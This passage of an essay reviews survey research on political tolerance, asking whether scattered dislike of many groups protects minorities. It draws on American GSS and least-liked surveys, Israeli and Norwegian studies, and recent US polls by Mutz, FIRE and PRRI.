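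Mather and Tranby (2014), in *New Dimensions of Tolerance*, applied the same technique to answers about least-liked groups. They also found four profiles and argued that a single scale from intolerant to tolerant was too simple.

### Consistency on the tolerant side

If consistent people decide the outcome, it matters which way they lean. *Principled Tolerance and the American Mass Public* (Sniderman, Tetlock and colleagues, 1989) used the 1977 General Social Survey to examine whether people who tolerated several groups did so on principle or for reasons peculiar to each group. Sympathy with the left, for example, might lead someone to let both an atheist and a Communist speak. Selected results were checked against the 1980 and 1984 surveys.

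They first allowed for how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, and counted only the remaining consistency as principled. They objected that McCutcheon's method assumed from the start that principle explained all the correlation. Even on their stricter test, they concluded that substantial numbers of Americans supported many forms of tolerance on principle.

In the survey, people with racist views were less willing than others to let a racist speak, the opposite of what we would expect if people defended only the groups they agree with. Among people who strongly rejected the idea that whites had a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods, 70% would let someone who believed in Black genetic inferiority give a speech, compared with 50% of those who strongly agreed with the idea.

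People with no religious preference were more willing than those with one to grant rights to every group, and the gap was only slightly larger for atheists than for other groups. Among people with no religious preference, 95% would let an atheist speak, compared with 61% of people who had one. Education may explain part of these gaps, since more educated people are more tolerant of nearly every group in these surveys.

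The 1984 data that Bobo and Licari used support the same conclusion. Their scale counted how many of 15 rights a person would grant, three for each of five groups. The average was 9.06 and the standard deviation was 5.01. If people had answered each question independently, with the same overall support for each right, the standard deviation would have been about 1.9. Many people must therefore have been near one end of the scale or the other, granting nearly everything or very little. General tolerance explained 48.2% of the variation in answers, while a separate pattern of treating racists and gay men differently explained 7.4%.

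This counts against the second assumption, that people would not also repress the groups they dislike less. It also changes the explanation for why minorities were safe. The majorities that would have let each of the five groups speak in 1984 must have included many of the same people. Their tolerance protected minorities, which is a different safeguard from disagreement about whom to repress.

### How many groups people would ban in 2005

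Gibson's 2005 survey had a response rate of 40% and a margin of error of about three points. Respondents were fairly scattered in which group they disliked most, but much of the scatter disappeared when they named their three most disliked groups. According to the Center for Democracy and Civil Society reprint, 71.3% included the Klan and 63.1% included Nazis. Radical Muslims came next, at 37.4%. Gibson still thought one could call this distribution pluralistic, because the Klan and Nazis hardly mattered in American politics by then.

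Respondents also rated an average of 2.9 further groups as low as the least disliked of their three. The typical person therefore strongly disliked about six groups, which is close to the ten-group example. But people did not always want to ban the groups they disliked. Interviewers asked about the rights of a second group, usually the person's third choice, and 57.4% would not let it demonstrate, compared with 59.7% for the group they disliked most. If that pattern held for all six groups and people would ban no others, the average person would ban demonstrations by about 3.4 of ten groups, so average support for banning a group's demonstrations would be about 34%.

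A more direct question asked how people would react if the authorities had banned a group's rallies in their community:

| Group | Supported the ban | Opposed the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Radical Muslims | 56.8% | 38.9% |
| US Communists | 53.6% | 41.0% |
| Atheists | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Religious fundamentalists | 39.1% | 52.6% |

Average support here is 49%, well above the rough estimate of 34%. The gap may be partly because three of the four groups chosen were widely disliked, and partly because people were asked only to accept a ban.

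Of the Americans surveyed, 28.9% would have tolerated rallies by all four groups, and 33.9% would have tolerated none. If people had judged each group independently, those shares would have been about 4% and 9%. Nearly two thirds of respondents therefore gave the same answer for Communists, religious fundamentalists, atheists and radical Muslims.

About three quarters of those who opposed the ban on radical Muslims therefore tolerated all four groups. Only about a quarter would ban another group on the list. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement among the intolerant provides most of the protection. The evidence is not decisive, because the list left out the Klan and Nazis. Someone who wanted to silence only the Klan would count as tolerating all four groups, even though the theory relies on such voters.

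### Silence without a law

The discussion so far concerns whether a ban would pass. *The Political Consequences of Intolerance* (Gibson 1992) argues that ordinary people's intolerance matters even when it has little effect on policy, because it can make others afraid to speak. In a national survey, people who did not feel free to express themselves politically had less varied groups of friends, less tolerant spouses and less tolerant communities. They were more likely to be intolerant themselves. *Does Intolerance Dampen Dissent?* (Claassen and Gibson 2018) reports that Gibson found in 1995 that Black Americans also felt freer in more tolerant communities, even when the measure of tolerance included tolerance of racists.

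The German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a mechanism for self-censorship that she called the spiral of silence. A person who expresses an unpopular view meets hostility and learns to keep quiet. Other people then hear the view less often and think it rarer than it is, so those who share it become more reluctant to speak. The hostility can come from a small number of people. *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*, published by Middle Tennessee State University, describes an "aggressive minority" that might end friendships or refuse to attend holiday dinners.

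Stouffer had asked in 1954 whether people felt as free to speak as they used to. Surveys in 1987 and 2005 repeated the questions:

| Answer | 1954 | 1987 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone feels as free to speak out as before | 55.6% | 52.6% | 42.6% |
| I feel as free to speak my mind as I used to | 84.7% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| I feel less free to speak my mind | 13.4% | 20.5% | 24.1% |

At the height of the Red Scare, nearly 85% of Americans felt as free as they had before. Gibson inferred that the repression of those years fell on a fairly small political minority. By 2005 more people felt less free, although intolerance seemed to have declined somewhat. Gibson attributed this to the number of groups that people would not tolerate. Hostility had once focused on the left, but now some Communists, some fundamentalists and some sympathisers with other groups all felt unfree. In a passage that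 Stevens quotes, Gibson wrote that "the cumulative effect is more widespread feelings of lack of freedom".

### How much hostility it takes to silence someone

Gibson's argument depends on how fear responds to hostility. Suppose each of the eight groups has 30 members among the thousand voters. In the focused case, 80% of the public is hostile to one group. In the scattered case, 10% is hostile to each of the eight.

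| When members keep quiet | Silenced if hostility is focused | Silenced if hostility is scattered |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share of the public that is hostile | 24 | 24 |
| When at least one of ten people they deal with is hostile | 30 | about 156 |
| Only when a majority is hostile | 30 | 0 |

Scattering the hostility leaves the number of people silenced unchanged in the first row, multiplies it by five in the second and reduces it to zero in the third. Gibson is right if a little hostility silences most of the people that a lot would, while Sullivan and his colleagues are right if people start to worry only when a majority is against them. The number of people silenced also doesn't show how much each of them had to fear. A Communist in 1954 risked losing a job, while many people who kept quiet in 2005 may have feared only an unpleasant argument.

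The survey allows a rough check of Gibson's account, because he compared people sympathetic to different groups. According to Good Authority, more than 60% of those sympathetic to US Communists, militarists or radical Muslims felt constrained in what they could say, which fits his account. But only about 40% of those sympathetic to atheists felt constrained, even though 79.6% of the public disliked atheists. More than half of those sympathetic to Christian fundamentalists felt constrained, although only 39.1% of the public disliked fundamentalists. If hostility were the main cause, more of those sympathetic to atheists should have felt constrained than of those sympathetic to fundamentalists.

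Feeling unfree may therefore have little to do with how many people are hostile, although Gibson's inference that a hostile minority is enough to frighten people also remains possible. Sympathisers' own intolerance was a better predictor of whether they felt constrained, with a correlation of 0.65 across the ten groups. People who would deny rights to others may assume that others would do the same to them. With only ten groups, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9.

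### Other reasons for feeling less free

Stouffer's questions are also a poor measure of how free people felt, because respondents had to compare the present with the past. Someone who had always been afraid to speak could truthfully answer "as free as I used to", so the 84.7% in 1954 may include people who had never felt free. A rise in the number who feel less free also does not necessarily mean that people had less freedom in 2005 than in 1954.

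Questions about specific activities show a different trend. In 1987, 38.2% of Americans thought the government would not let them organise a protest march against it, and by 2005 this had fallen to 32.5%. Among Black Americans, the share who thought the same about organising a public meeting fell from 63.7% to 49.5%. Gibson could reply that these questions are about the government, while he meant fear of other people. Even so, the claim that Americans lost freedom between 1987 and 2005 is too broad.

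Public intolerance also declined over much of the period. Davis tracked answers about the five Stouffer-style groups in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2006 and found that tolerance of all five rose steadily. The least tolerant parts of the population changed fastest. So if intolerance made people feel less free, it must have spread to new groups quickly enough to outweigh its general decline. A fixed list of five groups would miss some of that spread, but Gibson's comparison cannot show that it happened, because there was no least-liked survey in 1954.

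Political events are another possible cause. The 2005 survey followed the September 2001 attacks and the Patriot Act, a law that critics saw as a return to McCarthyism. The share who thought everyone felt as free as before fell ten points between 1987 and 2005, after falling three points in the previous 33 years.

Gibson's own later work is the strongest evidence against blaming intolerance for self-censorship. In *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, Gibson and Sutherland found that the share of Americans who did not feel free to express their views had tripled since the McCarthy years, to more than four in ten by 2020. Self-censorship was unrelated to opposition to full civil liberties, but it rose with affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. This does not prove that polarisation caused the change, since many other things in American life changed over the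 same decades.

This may not contradict the 1992 article, because a person can oppose wiretapping and still be unpleasant to a neighbour whose opinions they dislike. But if the hostility that silences people differs from the intolerance that surveys usually measure, the number of groups people list as enemies is a poor guide to how many people will keep quiet.

### Protest in 365 metropolitan areas

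Comparing places avoids some of the difficulties of comparing decades, and counting protests lets researchers study what people do instead of how free they feel. Claassen and Gibson estimated political tolerance in 365 American metropolitan areas and compared it with the number of protests in each from 2007 to 2011. They combined five annual surveys, with 3,133 respondents in total. Of the eight questions measuring tolerance, three were about what disliked groups should be free to do, and five were about civil liberties in general, such as whether the government should monitor people's communications.

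This left an average of about ten respondents per area, and nearly 50 areas had none. Claassen and Gibson therefore used a statistical model to predict a person's tolerance from age, sex, race, education and location, then combined it with census figures to estimate the average for each area. Their protest counts came from GDELT, a database of events that software finds in news reports.

More tolerant areas had more protests. A two-standard-deviation rise in tolerance, from below average to above average, went with a 77% higher rate of protest after the researchers controlled for income, inequality, ethnic diversity, voting and other factors. That is the difference between 8.2 and 14.6 protests a year in a large area, and between 1.0 and 1.8 in a small one. The 77% figure is uncertain. Judging by its standard error, the true value could plausibly be between about 23% and 150%.

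Claassen and Gibson checked two alternative explanations. The first was that past protests had made people more tolerant. Adding the number of protests from 2002 to 2006 to the model weakened the relationship but did not eliminate it, reducing the 77% to roughly 59%. The second was that tolerant areas were more politically active in general, but their voter turnout in 2012 was slightly lower, which suggests that tolerance is linked to protest in particular.

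The study does not clearly separate the effect of tolerance from the effect of who lives in tolerant places. The most tolerant areas included college towns such as Boulder and Ithaca. The model that estimated tolerance used each area's share of residents with bachelor's degrees, but the model of protest controlled only for students and high-school diplomas, not for those degrees. Some of the apparent effect of tolerance may therefore come from having many graduates. One survey question was also about police investigations of protesters, so places where people like protesting may score as tolerant partly for that reason.

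The protest counts also have problems. Claassen and Gibson dropped the Washington area, where the software recorded 1,261 protests a year, because it probably mistook diplomatic statements ("Washington protested") for demonstrations. They also found a rank correlation of 0.80 between GDELT's count of protests in each state and a hand-collected count, but this is weaker evidence that the counts are accurate than it seems, because populous states have more protests on any count.

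Even if tolerance does encourage protest, the result supports only part of Gibson's case. It suggests that intolerance can discourage dissent without a new law, contrary to the fifth assumption. But the study measured only how intolerant each area was, not how many groups the intolerance was spread over. Researchers would have to compare places that are equally intolerant but differ in their effective number of targets to test whether scattered intolerance silences more people than focused intolerance.

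Law and social pressure can also affect each other. In a 1989 study of the Vietnam War years, Gibson found that states with more tolerant publics had placed more restrictions on campus protest. He argued that tolerance had made protests more common, and that state governments had then reacted against them.

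## Countries where dislike settled on one group (1980–2023)

If scattered dislikes protect minorities, unpopular groups should be worse off in countries where most people dislike the same group. Israel became the main place to test this. According to *Tolerance and threat revisited*, by Shamir, Hutchison and colleagues, researchers have surveyed political tolerance there more often than anywhere except the United States. Sullivan and the Israeli political scientist Michal Shamir ran the first large survey in Israel in 1980.

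### Mirror-image enemies in Israel

Shamir and Sullivan (1983), in *The Political Context of Tolerance*, fitted the same statistical model to American and Israeli answers. The least-liked method made this possible even though Americans and Israelis disliked different groups. They found that the social and psychological processes behind tolerance were very similar in both countries, but political differences changed how much particular traits mattered.

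A 1985 book by Sullivan, Shamir, Patrick Walsh and Nigel Roberts added New Zealand. In a review of the book, Gosselin (1989) reports that personality affected intolerance in much the same way in all three countries, while the effect of political factors depended on each country's history. The results suggested that people are naturally intolerant of groups they oppose, and that only a strong belief in democratic ideals and the laws that express them can overcome this.

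So Israelis' dislike was unusually concentrated, though their psychology did not seem unusual. In *Jews and Arabs in Israel*, Shamir and Sullivan (1985) analysed separate samples of the two communities, with Jewish interviewers questioning Jews in Hebrew and Arab interviewers questioning Arabs in Arabic. Both communities were generally intolerant. Arabs overwhelmingly picked Jewish right-wing groups as their targets, and Jews picked Arab left-wing groups. Shamir and Sullivan called this focused intolerance on both sides.

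When two groups are equally intolerant of each other, the smaller one is in much more danger. Suppose five in six citizens belong to the majority, roughly the balance in Israel at the time, and 70% of each community would ban the other's parties. Banning the minority's parties then has the support of 58% of all citizens, while banning the majority's has 12%. If the people who favor these bans name only each other's parties, the effective number of targets is about 1.6.

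Yet Israel's Arab citizens could vote in the 1980s and elected members of parliament. They had lived under military rule until 1966, so the harshest restrictions ended well before anyone measured how concentrated the dislike was.

The restrictions that Israel did adopt in the 1980s fit the theory only partly. In *Political Intolerance among Masses and Elites in Israel*, Shamir (1991) studied how the political system responded to two new parties. Kach was a Jewish party that wanted to expel Arabs, and the Progressive List for Peace was a joint Arab and Jewish party that favoured a Palestinian state. The Central Elections Committee, which is made up of party representatives, barred both from the 1984 election, but the Supreme Court let them run. In 1985, parliament passed a law allowing the committee to bar any party that rejected Israel as the state of the Jewish people, rejected its democratic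 character or incited racism. The committee barred Kach in 1988.

Shamir found that politicians cooperated, for partisan reasons, in limiting more groups rather than restraining each other. The 1985 law looks much like logrolling, since the right gained a legal ground for barring Arab nationalist parties and the left gained one for barring Kach. If so, disagreement about whom to repress lengthened the list of parties that the state could ban. Shamir also found that these moves came from politicians, although intolerance was widespread among the public.

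Israeli politicians may have been unusual in their intolerance of Kach. *Why Politicians Are More Tolerant* (Sullivan, Walsh, Shamir and colleagues, 1993) found that national legislators were more tolerant than the public in Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States. But the gap was smaller in Israel, and members of its parliament were less tolerant of Kach than the public was. In 1985 only 70% of the Israeli public and 69% of its legislators endorsed freedom of speech, compared with around 90% in the other countries. People who support democratic norms are generally more tolerant, but Israel was also an exception to this. The researchers called this the paradox of tolerance, meaning that someone can want to ban a party like Kach because they value democracy.

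### Too few countries, too many differences

Caspi and Seligson (1983), in *Toward an empirical theory of tolerance*, used surveys from Israel and Costa Rica to examine whether pluralistic intolerance could explain how democracy survives in an intolerant country. The explanation did not seem to apply in either country, and they concluded that tolerance alone could not explain why democracies survive.

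This counts against the strong claim that a democracy survives only because its citizens dislike different groups. It is weaker evidence on whether such disagreement protects minorities, because a democracy can survive while it represses one. Costa Rica's constitution barred Communist parties until 1975, and the country held competitive elections for decades under that ban.

Britain had high support for free speech and one group that many politicians found very hard to tolerate. *Why Politicians Are More Tolerant* used a tolerance scale with a midpoint of 18. Members of the British parliament who picked Sinn Féin as their least-liked group averaged 16.1, while those who picked any other group averaged 22.4. Sinn Féin was the political ally of the Irish Republican Army, and from 1988 to 1994 the government stopped broadcasters from airing its representatives' voices. The IRA was killing people,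 which would explain both the hostility and the ban, although a defender of the theory could cite the case as focused hostility followed by repression.

In *Putting Up With Fellow Russians*, Gibson (1998) tried to predict repression in Russia from the kind of intolerance people held. Early surveys had found tolerance "in terribly short supply", and Gibson looked for four attributes of public opinion that would make political consequences more likely. Gibson found several and concluded that Russian intolerance might well become "pernicious", especially for unpopular minorities. The study did not examine any cases of repression. Gibson also warned that intolerant attitudes often do not lead to intolerant acts, and that those acts do not always lead to repressive policy.

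The Russian government has since become far more repressive, but this is weak evidence for the prediction, because a government that controls elections and television can silence its critics without much public support.

South Africa's apartheid government banned the African National Congress in 1960, when Black South Africans, most of the population, could not vote in national elections. A least-liked survey of all adults might have found no majority for the ban, but that would not have prevented it. After everyone had gained the vote, Gibson and Amanda Gouws ran experiments in South Africa on persuading people to tolerate their opponents. *Enigmas of Intolerance* (Gibson, 2006) drew on the Russian and South African research and still listed several major unanswered questions about intolerance.

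Comparing so few cases can't establish that concentrated dislike causes repression. Israel and New Zealand differed in how much their people agreed about enemies, but also in their wars, ethnic divisions and party systems, any of which could explain why one restricted more groups. Courts also matter, since the Israeli Supreme Court kept two parties on the ballot in 1984.

Shamir and Sullivan chose very different countries, in what they called a modified most-different-systems design. This helps test whether the same psychology appears everywhere. If fear of a group reduces tolerance in two very different countries, the differences between them probably do not produce that relationship. But because the countries differ in so many ways, the design is poorly suited to showing which difference made one more repressive. Following one country through calm and violent years avoids some of this problem,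 because its courts and electoral rules change more slowly than how threatened its people feel.

### Attacks from outside

Such evidence from Israel spans decades. In *Conflict, identity, and tolerance*, Shamir and Sagiv-Schifter (2006) used five surveys of Israeli Jews from January 2000 to June 2002. The first came before the Al-Aqsa Intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. They focused on whether conflict might reduce tolerance by making people feel more threatened and identify more strongly with their own group.

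But identification doesn't always have that effect. *Left-Right Social Identity and the Polarization of Political Tolerance* reports that Jewish leftists with a stronger leftist identity were more tolerant of groups they opposed. The effect seems to depend on the norms attached to the identity.

Over a longer period, Peffley, Hutchison and Shamir (2015), in *The Impact of Persistent Terrorism on Political Tolerance*, found that attacks between 1980 and 2011 reduced tolerance much more among Israelis on the right, who also became more sensitive to terrorism over time. Peffley, Hutchison and Shamir (2022), in *Terrorism and Political Tolerance toward "Fellow Travelers"*, then examined which groups lost support. They combined 18 surveys of Israeli Jews with records of close to 1,500 attacks, most of them by Palestinian groups in the West Bank and Gaza. The surveys asked whether three sorts of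 people inside Israel should be allowed to demonstrate:

- Arab political groups, such as the Islamic Movement
- Jewish left-wing groups, such as Peace Now
- Arab citizens in general

When terrorism increased, Jews on the right became less willing to let any of the three groups demonstrate, although none of the three had carried out the attacks. Jews on the right made no distinction between Arab political groups and ordinary Arab citizens. Jews in the centre and on the left did not become less tolerant.

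Peffley and colleagues call this a diffusion of intolerance. In a least-liked survey, it could look like pluralistic intolerance. Suppose 45% of voters would ban Arab parties, and after an attack the same people also want to ban Peace Now. If half of them now name Peace Now as the group they like least, the effective number of targets rises from 1 to 2. Yet 45% of voters still want to ban Arab parties, and the same 45% now want to ban Peace Now too.

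The finding also suggests a limit, because a ban that only the right supported would fall just short of a majority. In surveys from 2021 to 2023, between 43% and 47% of Israelis called themselves right-wing. Right-wing parties can still govern with allies. Peffley and colleagues write that public support allowed right-wing governments to pass laws limiting the rights of Arab parties and citizens. That is plausible, but their study measured opinion and did not test what caused the laws.

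Those surveys also recorded a sudden shift in whom people disliked. Hirsch-Hoefler, Elad-Strenger and Kretchner (2024), in *Political Extremism in Israel*, asked about 1,600 Israeli Jews in spring 2022, and a similar number in June 2023, to name the group they liked least:

| Group | May–June 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Arab citizens of Israel | 34% | 20–22% |
| Immigrants and refugees from Africa | 18% | about 24% |
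| Ultra-Orthodox Jews | 19% | 23% |
| Leftists | 13–15% | 13–15% |
| Jewish settlers | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| LGBT people | 4% | 6% |

Hirsch-Hoefler and colleagues suggest that a wave of attacks that began in late March 2022 may explain the higher figure for Arab citizens. That figure had been 20–22% the previous winter and was back in that range by October. The effective number of targets was roughly 5.8 in spring 2022 and 6.4 in June 2023, a small difference given that the spring rise made Arab citizens by far the most common choice.

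These surveys asked about social groups such as the ultra-Orthodox, whereas those in the 1980s asked about political groups. That makes it unsafe to conclude from the figures that Jewish opinion has become much more scattered. Dislike was also more concentrated within each political camp than among Jews overall. Depending on the survey, 28–46% of right-wing Jews named Arab citizens, while 40–50% of left-wing Jews named the ultra-Orthodox.

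War seems to have had a similar temporary effect. Tel Aviv University's *Israel's National Polarization Index 2026* (2026) reports that hostility between Jews and Arabs was 39.6 points in August 2023, two months before the war began, rose to 49.8 in May 2024, and fell back to 41.5 by May 2026. By then hostility between secular and ultra-Orthodox Jews had reached 48 points, up from 34.7 before the war. The index does not measure support for bans, but it suggests that a domestic group can replace a common enemy as the main target of hostility even after a major war.

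### Leaders who name an enemy

Peffley and colleagues argue that leaders do much to determine which of their fellow citizens people blame after an attack. A few days after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush visited a mosque and condemned attacks on American Muslims. After the terrorist attacks of 2015–2017, Marine Le Pen in France and Donald Trump in the United States proposed sweeping restrictions on Muslims' civil liberties.

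On the day of Israel's 2015 election, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned supporters that Arab citizens were voting in large numbers. Marc Hutchison, one of Peffley's co-authors, told the University of Rhode Island that Netanyahu's tactics had obviously worked, because his Likud party did much better than the polls had predicted. The result is weak evidence of this, because Likud could have gained for other reasons, such as right-wing voters switching from smaller parties.

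The effects of leaders and events are hard to separate, since leaders usually name an enemy when people are already afraid. But a crisis alone may not be enough to focus dislike on one group. Gibson and Marc Morjé Howard found little sign that Russians blamed Jews for the hardships of the 1990s, despite Russia's long history of antisemitism.

### When tolerant people oppose a meeting

People who don't particularly dislike a group can also form a majority against it. Sniderman describes an experiment that he and Elisabeth Ivarsflaten published in 2022. They asked a nationally representative sample of Norwegians whether Muslims should be allowed to hold a public event. The survey randomly varied the event's topic ("Islamic values" or "conservative ideas about women") and its purpose (to explain or to preach).

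In three of the four versions, only a minority opposed the event. In the fourth, where the purpose was to preach conservative ideas about women, two in three opposed it.

Sniderman argues that preaching calls on people to act, which makes a conflict over values much more intense. Someone who supports equal rights for both Muslims and women then has to choose between them. The answers fit this explanation. Intolerant people opposed the event whatever its topic or purpose, so the change came from people who scored as tolerant, who overwhelmingly accepted an event to explain Islamic values but overwhelmingly opposed one to preach conservative ideas about women.

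This is a serious problem for any minority that relies on consistently tolerant people. In the example of the thousand voters, 200 people opposed every ban. If most of them make an exception for one kind of message, a group that preaches it loses its most dependable defenders, even without an attack or a hostile politician.

It is less clear that these Norwegians were tolerant to begin with. The experiment classified them by how strongly they wanted to avoid prejudice, and many may not have objected to an event explaining Islamic values. Sniderman acknowledges that their belief in equal rights might be superficial, and that a single experiment in one country needs repeating.

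Another possibility was that people were reacting to Islam itself. A second Norwegian experiment tested this by asking respondents whether a public library should rent a room to a group that planned to condemn homosexuality as a sin. Half heard that the group would preach conservative Islamic values, and half that it would preach conservative Christian values. Only 14% would rent the room to the Muslim group and 19% to the Christian group.

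Muslims probably faced some extra hostility, because the reported margins of error imply a gap of between 2 and 8 points. Sniderman goes a little too far in treating this gap as no real difference, but it is small compared with the opposition both groups faced.

Disagreement about whom to repress would not have helped either group, because people objected to the same message from both. Refusing to rent out a library room is also much milder than banning a rally. As Sniderman notes, no one has a right to rent such a room, and some people who refused might have defended the same sermon in a church or mosque.

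Public opinion in Denmark remained more tolerant under pressure. In 2005 a Danish newspaper published cartoons of the prophet Muhammad, and the dispute grew into an international crisis in early 2006. Michael Bang Petersen, Rune Slothuus and Rune Stubager studied Danish opinion during the crisis. According to Sniderman, who joined the project later, ordinary Danes supported the civil liberties of Muslims as much as those of fellow Danes, even when the crisis was most intense.

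The crisis had given Danes an obvious common enemy, yet they did not single Muslims out for fewer rights. Equal support is not necessarily high support, but a simple account of threat would have predicted less support for Muslims' rights than for those of other groups. Perhaps the Danish and Norwegian results differ because the Danish finding concerned the rights of Muslims in general, while the Norwegian experiments asked about a particular message. Asking Danes in 2006 about a rally to preach conservative ideas about women would have helped to test that.

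## Where American dislike points now (2018–2026)

The Norwegians in Sniderman's experiments objected more to a message than to the people preaching it. Americans have also become less willing to allow offensive speech about race, gender or religion. This bears on the first assumption, that dislikes stay scattered, because people who agree on what nobody should say are close to agreeing on whom to silence.

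### Falling tolerance of offensive speech

Chong, Citrin and Levy (2022), in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States*, tracked answers to the General Social Survey from 1976 to 2018. They scored respondents' tolerance of different groups from 0 to 1, based on whether respondents would let a member of each group give a speech, teach at a college and have a book in the public library. Until about 1990, tolerance of racists, supporters of military rule and leftists (Communists and atheists) rose together. Tolerance of racists then stopped rising, and by the early 2000s it had begun to fall while tolerance of the other groups kept rising. By 2018 the score for racists was 0.17 below the score for supporters of military rule and 0.20 below the score for leftists. Davis's account of steadily growing tolerance for every group no longer holds for racists.

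Few people seem to have changed their minds. Almost all the shift came from younger generations replacing older ones, and each generation since the baby boomers has been less tolerant of racist speech than the one before. Such a trend is slow but also hard to reverse.

The biggest changes were among groups that used to defend everyone's rights. Among Americans born before the baby boom, college graduates scored about 0.20 higher than non-graduates on tolerance of racists, but among millennials the two score about the same. In the 1970s, supporters of racial equality were more willing than others to let a racist speak, but in the youngest generations they are less willing.

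Chong and his co-authors also ran a national experiment in 2021, which found that liberals and conservatives would restrict largely different kinds of speech. It randomly assigned people to answer questions about left-wing speech, right-wing speech or speech that offended minorities. Liberals were about equally tolerant of left-wing and right-wing speech, but more than 20 points less tolerant of speech that offended minorities. Conservatives tolerated right-wing speech and speech that offended minorities, but were more than 20 points less tolerant of left-wing speech.

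The liberal category may be broad. In surveys of registered California voters in 2016 and 2020, Chong and colleagues asked whether a public university should withdraw its invitation to a controversial speaker. Some speakers held moderate views, such as opposing affirmative action in admissions or saying that people should not automatically believe women who accuse men of sexual harassment. No more than 61% of respondents supported letting any of these moderates speak, and support for extreme speakers was only slightly lower. The rest were not all opponents, because respondents could answer "not sure", and cancelling a talk is much milder than banning a group. Still, if many people treat a critic of affirmative action much like an outright bigot, hostility to "racists" could reach well beyond racist organisations, as hostility to "Communists" reached union organisers in the 1950s.

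### Half the public names a racist group

Mutz ran four survey waves between February 2020 and October 2022 and, unlike the General Social Survey, let respondents choose which group they were asked about. Each wave had between 2,601 and 4,124 respondents, and 2,233 people took part in all four. Respondents picked the group they liked least from a list of nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning groups, then answered six questions about its rights. Two of the questions were new: whether the government should be able to monitor the group's email and social media accounts, and whether it should make social media companies censor the group's posts.

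In October 2022, 72% of respondents chose a right-leaning group. Half chose a racist group, a category that combines "racists", white supremacists and the Ku Klux Klan. Racist groups were the most common choice even among Republicans.

| October 2022 | Chose a right-leaning group | Chose a racist group | Entropy | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 65% | 1.37 | about 4 |
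| Independents | 74% | 51% | 1.80 | about 6 |
| Republicans | 41% | 30% | 2.09 | about 8 |

Democrats agree much more than Republicans on whom they dislike, but nearly all of the difference comes from people who chose racist groups. Among everyone else, each party has about eight effective targets.

The figures also depend on treating the three racist entries as one. If each party's choices had split evenly among the three, counting them separately would roughly double the Democratic figure to 8 and raise the Republican figure to about 11. Merging them seems right here because the groups are so similar.

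Racist groups come closer to being a common enemy than any American group since the Communists. The share of people who named one as the group they disliked most peaked at 57% in 2021. A ban could have passed that year with the support of 88% of those people, even if nobody else had wanted it. By October 2022, unanimous support among those who named a racist group would only have produced a tie. Other people would probably have supported a ban too, since Gibson's 2005 survey showed that many who do not put the Klan first still strongly dislike it.

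Yet the United States has not banned racist groups from speaking. The Supreme Court has consistently refused to make a First Amendment exception for hate speech, so hostility that might produce a ban in another country mostly does not produce one here. This counts against the idea that minorities are safe only while their enemies disagree about whom to repress, but it also shows how much their safety then depends on the courts.

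Mutz found that Democrats were less tolerant than Republicans of the groups they disliked, and less tolerant than independents even when the group was not racist. She suggests that making an exception for one group makes further exceptions easier. Another possible explanation is that less tolerant people became more likely to identify as Democrats, which a comparison of people who chose different groups cannot rule out.

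### How fast targets could converge

Of the people who took part in all four waves, 56% changed their least-liked group at least once, even when the racist groups are counted as one group. If people switched at a steady rate, about one in four changed groups between one wave and the next.

Their willingness to restrict the group's rights was much more stable. Mutz estimated the reliability of her tolerance measure at 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability here means how consistently the measure ranks people, setting aside real change over time. The General Social Survey questions, which ask about the same groups every time, are about as reliable. People seem to stay about as intolerant when their target changes, so a new common enemy could emerge if people who already want to silence somebody came to dislike the same group, even if nobody became less tolerant.

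This makes rapid convergence possible, but there was none in the surveys. Between October 2020 and October 2022, the share of people choosing a right-leaning group rose only from 70% to 72%, because most of the switches cancelled out. Some switches were probably not changes of mind, since a person who dislikes three groups about equally may name a different one each time. Targets will converge only if something pushes many people in the same direction, as attacks and politicians have done in other countries.

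Most people also stayed on one side of politics: 71% always named groups on the same side, while 29% named groups on both sides at different times. In October 2022, 28% of the public named a left-leaning group and 72% named a right-leaning one. Without people switching sides, only a right-leaning group could therefore have become a majority's first choice.

### A different list gives a different answer

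The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech advocacy group, applied a similar method to ideas. In its *National Speech Index* (2024), 1,000 Americans chose the most offensive of 12 statements. "All whites are racist oppressors" came first with 19%, followed by "America got what it deserved on 9/11" with 18% and "January 6th was a peaceful protest" with 12%. The effective number of targets is about 10, out of a possible 12.

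Six of the statements are recognisably left-wing and six right-wing. The left-wing ones drew 53% of the choices and the right-wing ones 47%, whereas 72% chose right-leaning groups in Mutz's survey. Opinion could have shifted in the 15 months between the two surveys, but the difference between their lists is a likelier explanation. FIRE's list includes no racist organisation, and Americans agree much more about the Klan than about statements like these.

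Disliking an idea is also different from wanting to punish the person who holds it. Respondents said what should happen to someone who had expressed the idea they found most offensive:

- 69% would not let the person teach at the local college.
- 52% would not let the person give a speech in their community.
- 41% would take the person's book out of the public library.
- 29% thought the person should lose their job.

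If the people who chose the top statement were typical, about 10% of the public both found it the most offensive and would stop the speech. That is close to the original example, in which each ban had 100 supporters out of 1,000.

Here the parties hardly differed. In a breakdown published by FIRE, 71% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans opposed letting such a person teach, and 45% of each party supported removing the book. This fits poorly with the finding that Democrats are less tolerant than Republicans. The reason may be that the Democrats in Mutz's study were mostly answering about racist groups, although she found the same gap for other groups.

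### Two parties, two targets

Spreading dislike across ten groups gives little protection if people who dislike different groups on the same side vote for the same party. PRRI, which researches religion and public life, interviewed 5,735 adults in November and December 2025. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America*, 73% of Democrats held right-wing groups responsible for most political violence, and 72% of Republicans blamed left-wing groups. These answers show how easily people reduce a long list of groups to two sides, though they don't measure support for banning any group.

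Suppose the thousand voters sort into two parties, with four of the eight groups on the left and four on the right. The 400 voters who want to ban a left-wing group all support the right-wing party, the other 400 intolerant voters support the left-wing party, and all 800 accept the other bans their party wants. Each ban now has 400 supporters instead of 100, which is still too few to win a separate vote. But if the right-wing party wins over 101 of the remaining 200 voters by promising lower taxes, it takes office by 501 to 499 and can ban all four left-wing groups. When it loses power, the other party can lift those bans and impose its own.

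A governing party needs even less agreement. If its legislators do whatever most of their voters want, 251 of those 501 voters are enough, or about a quarter of the electorate.

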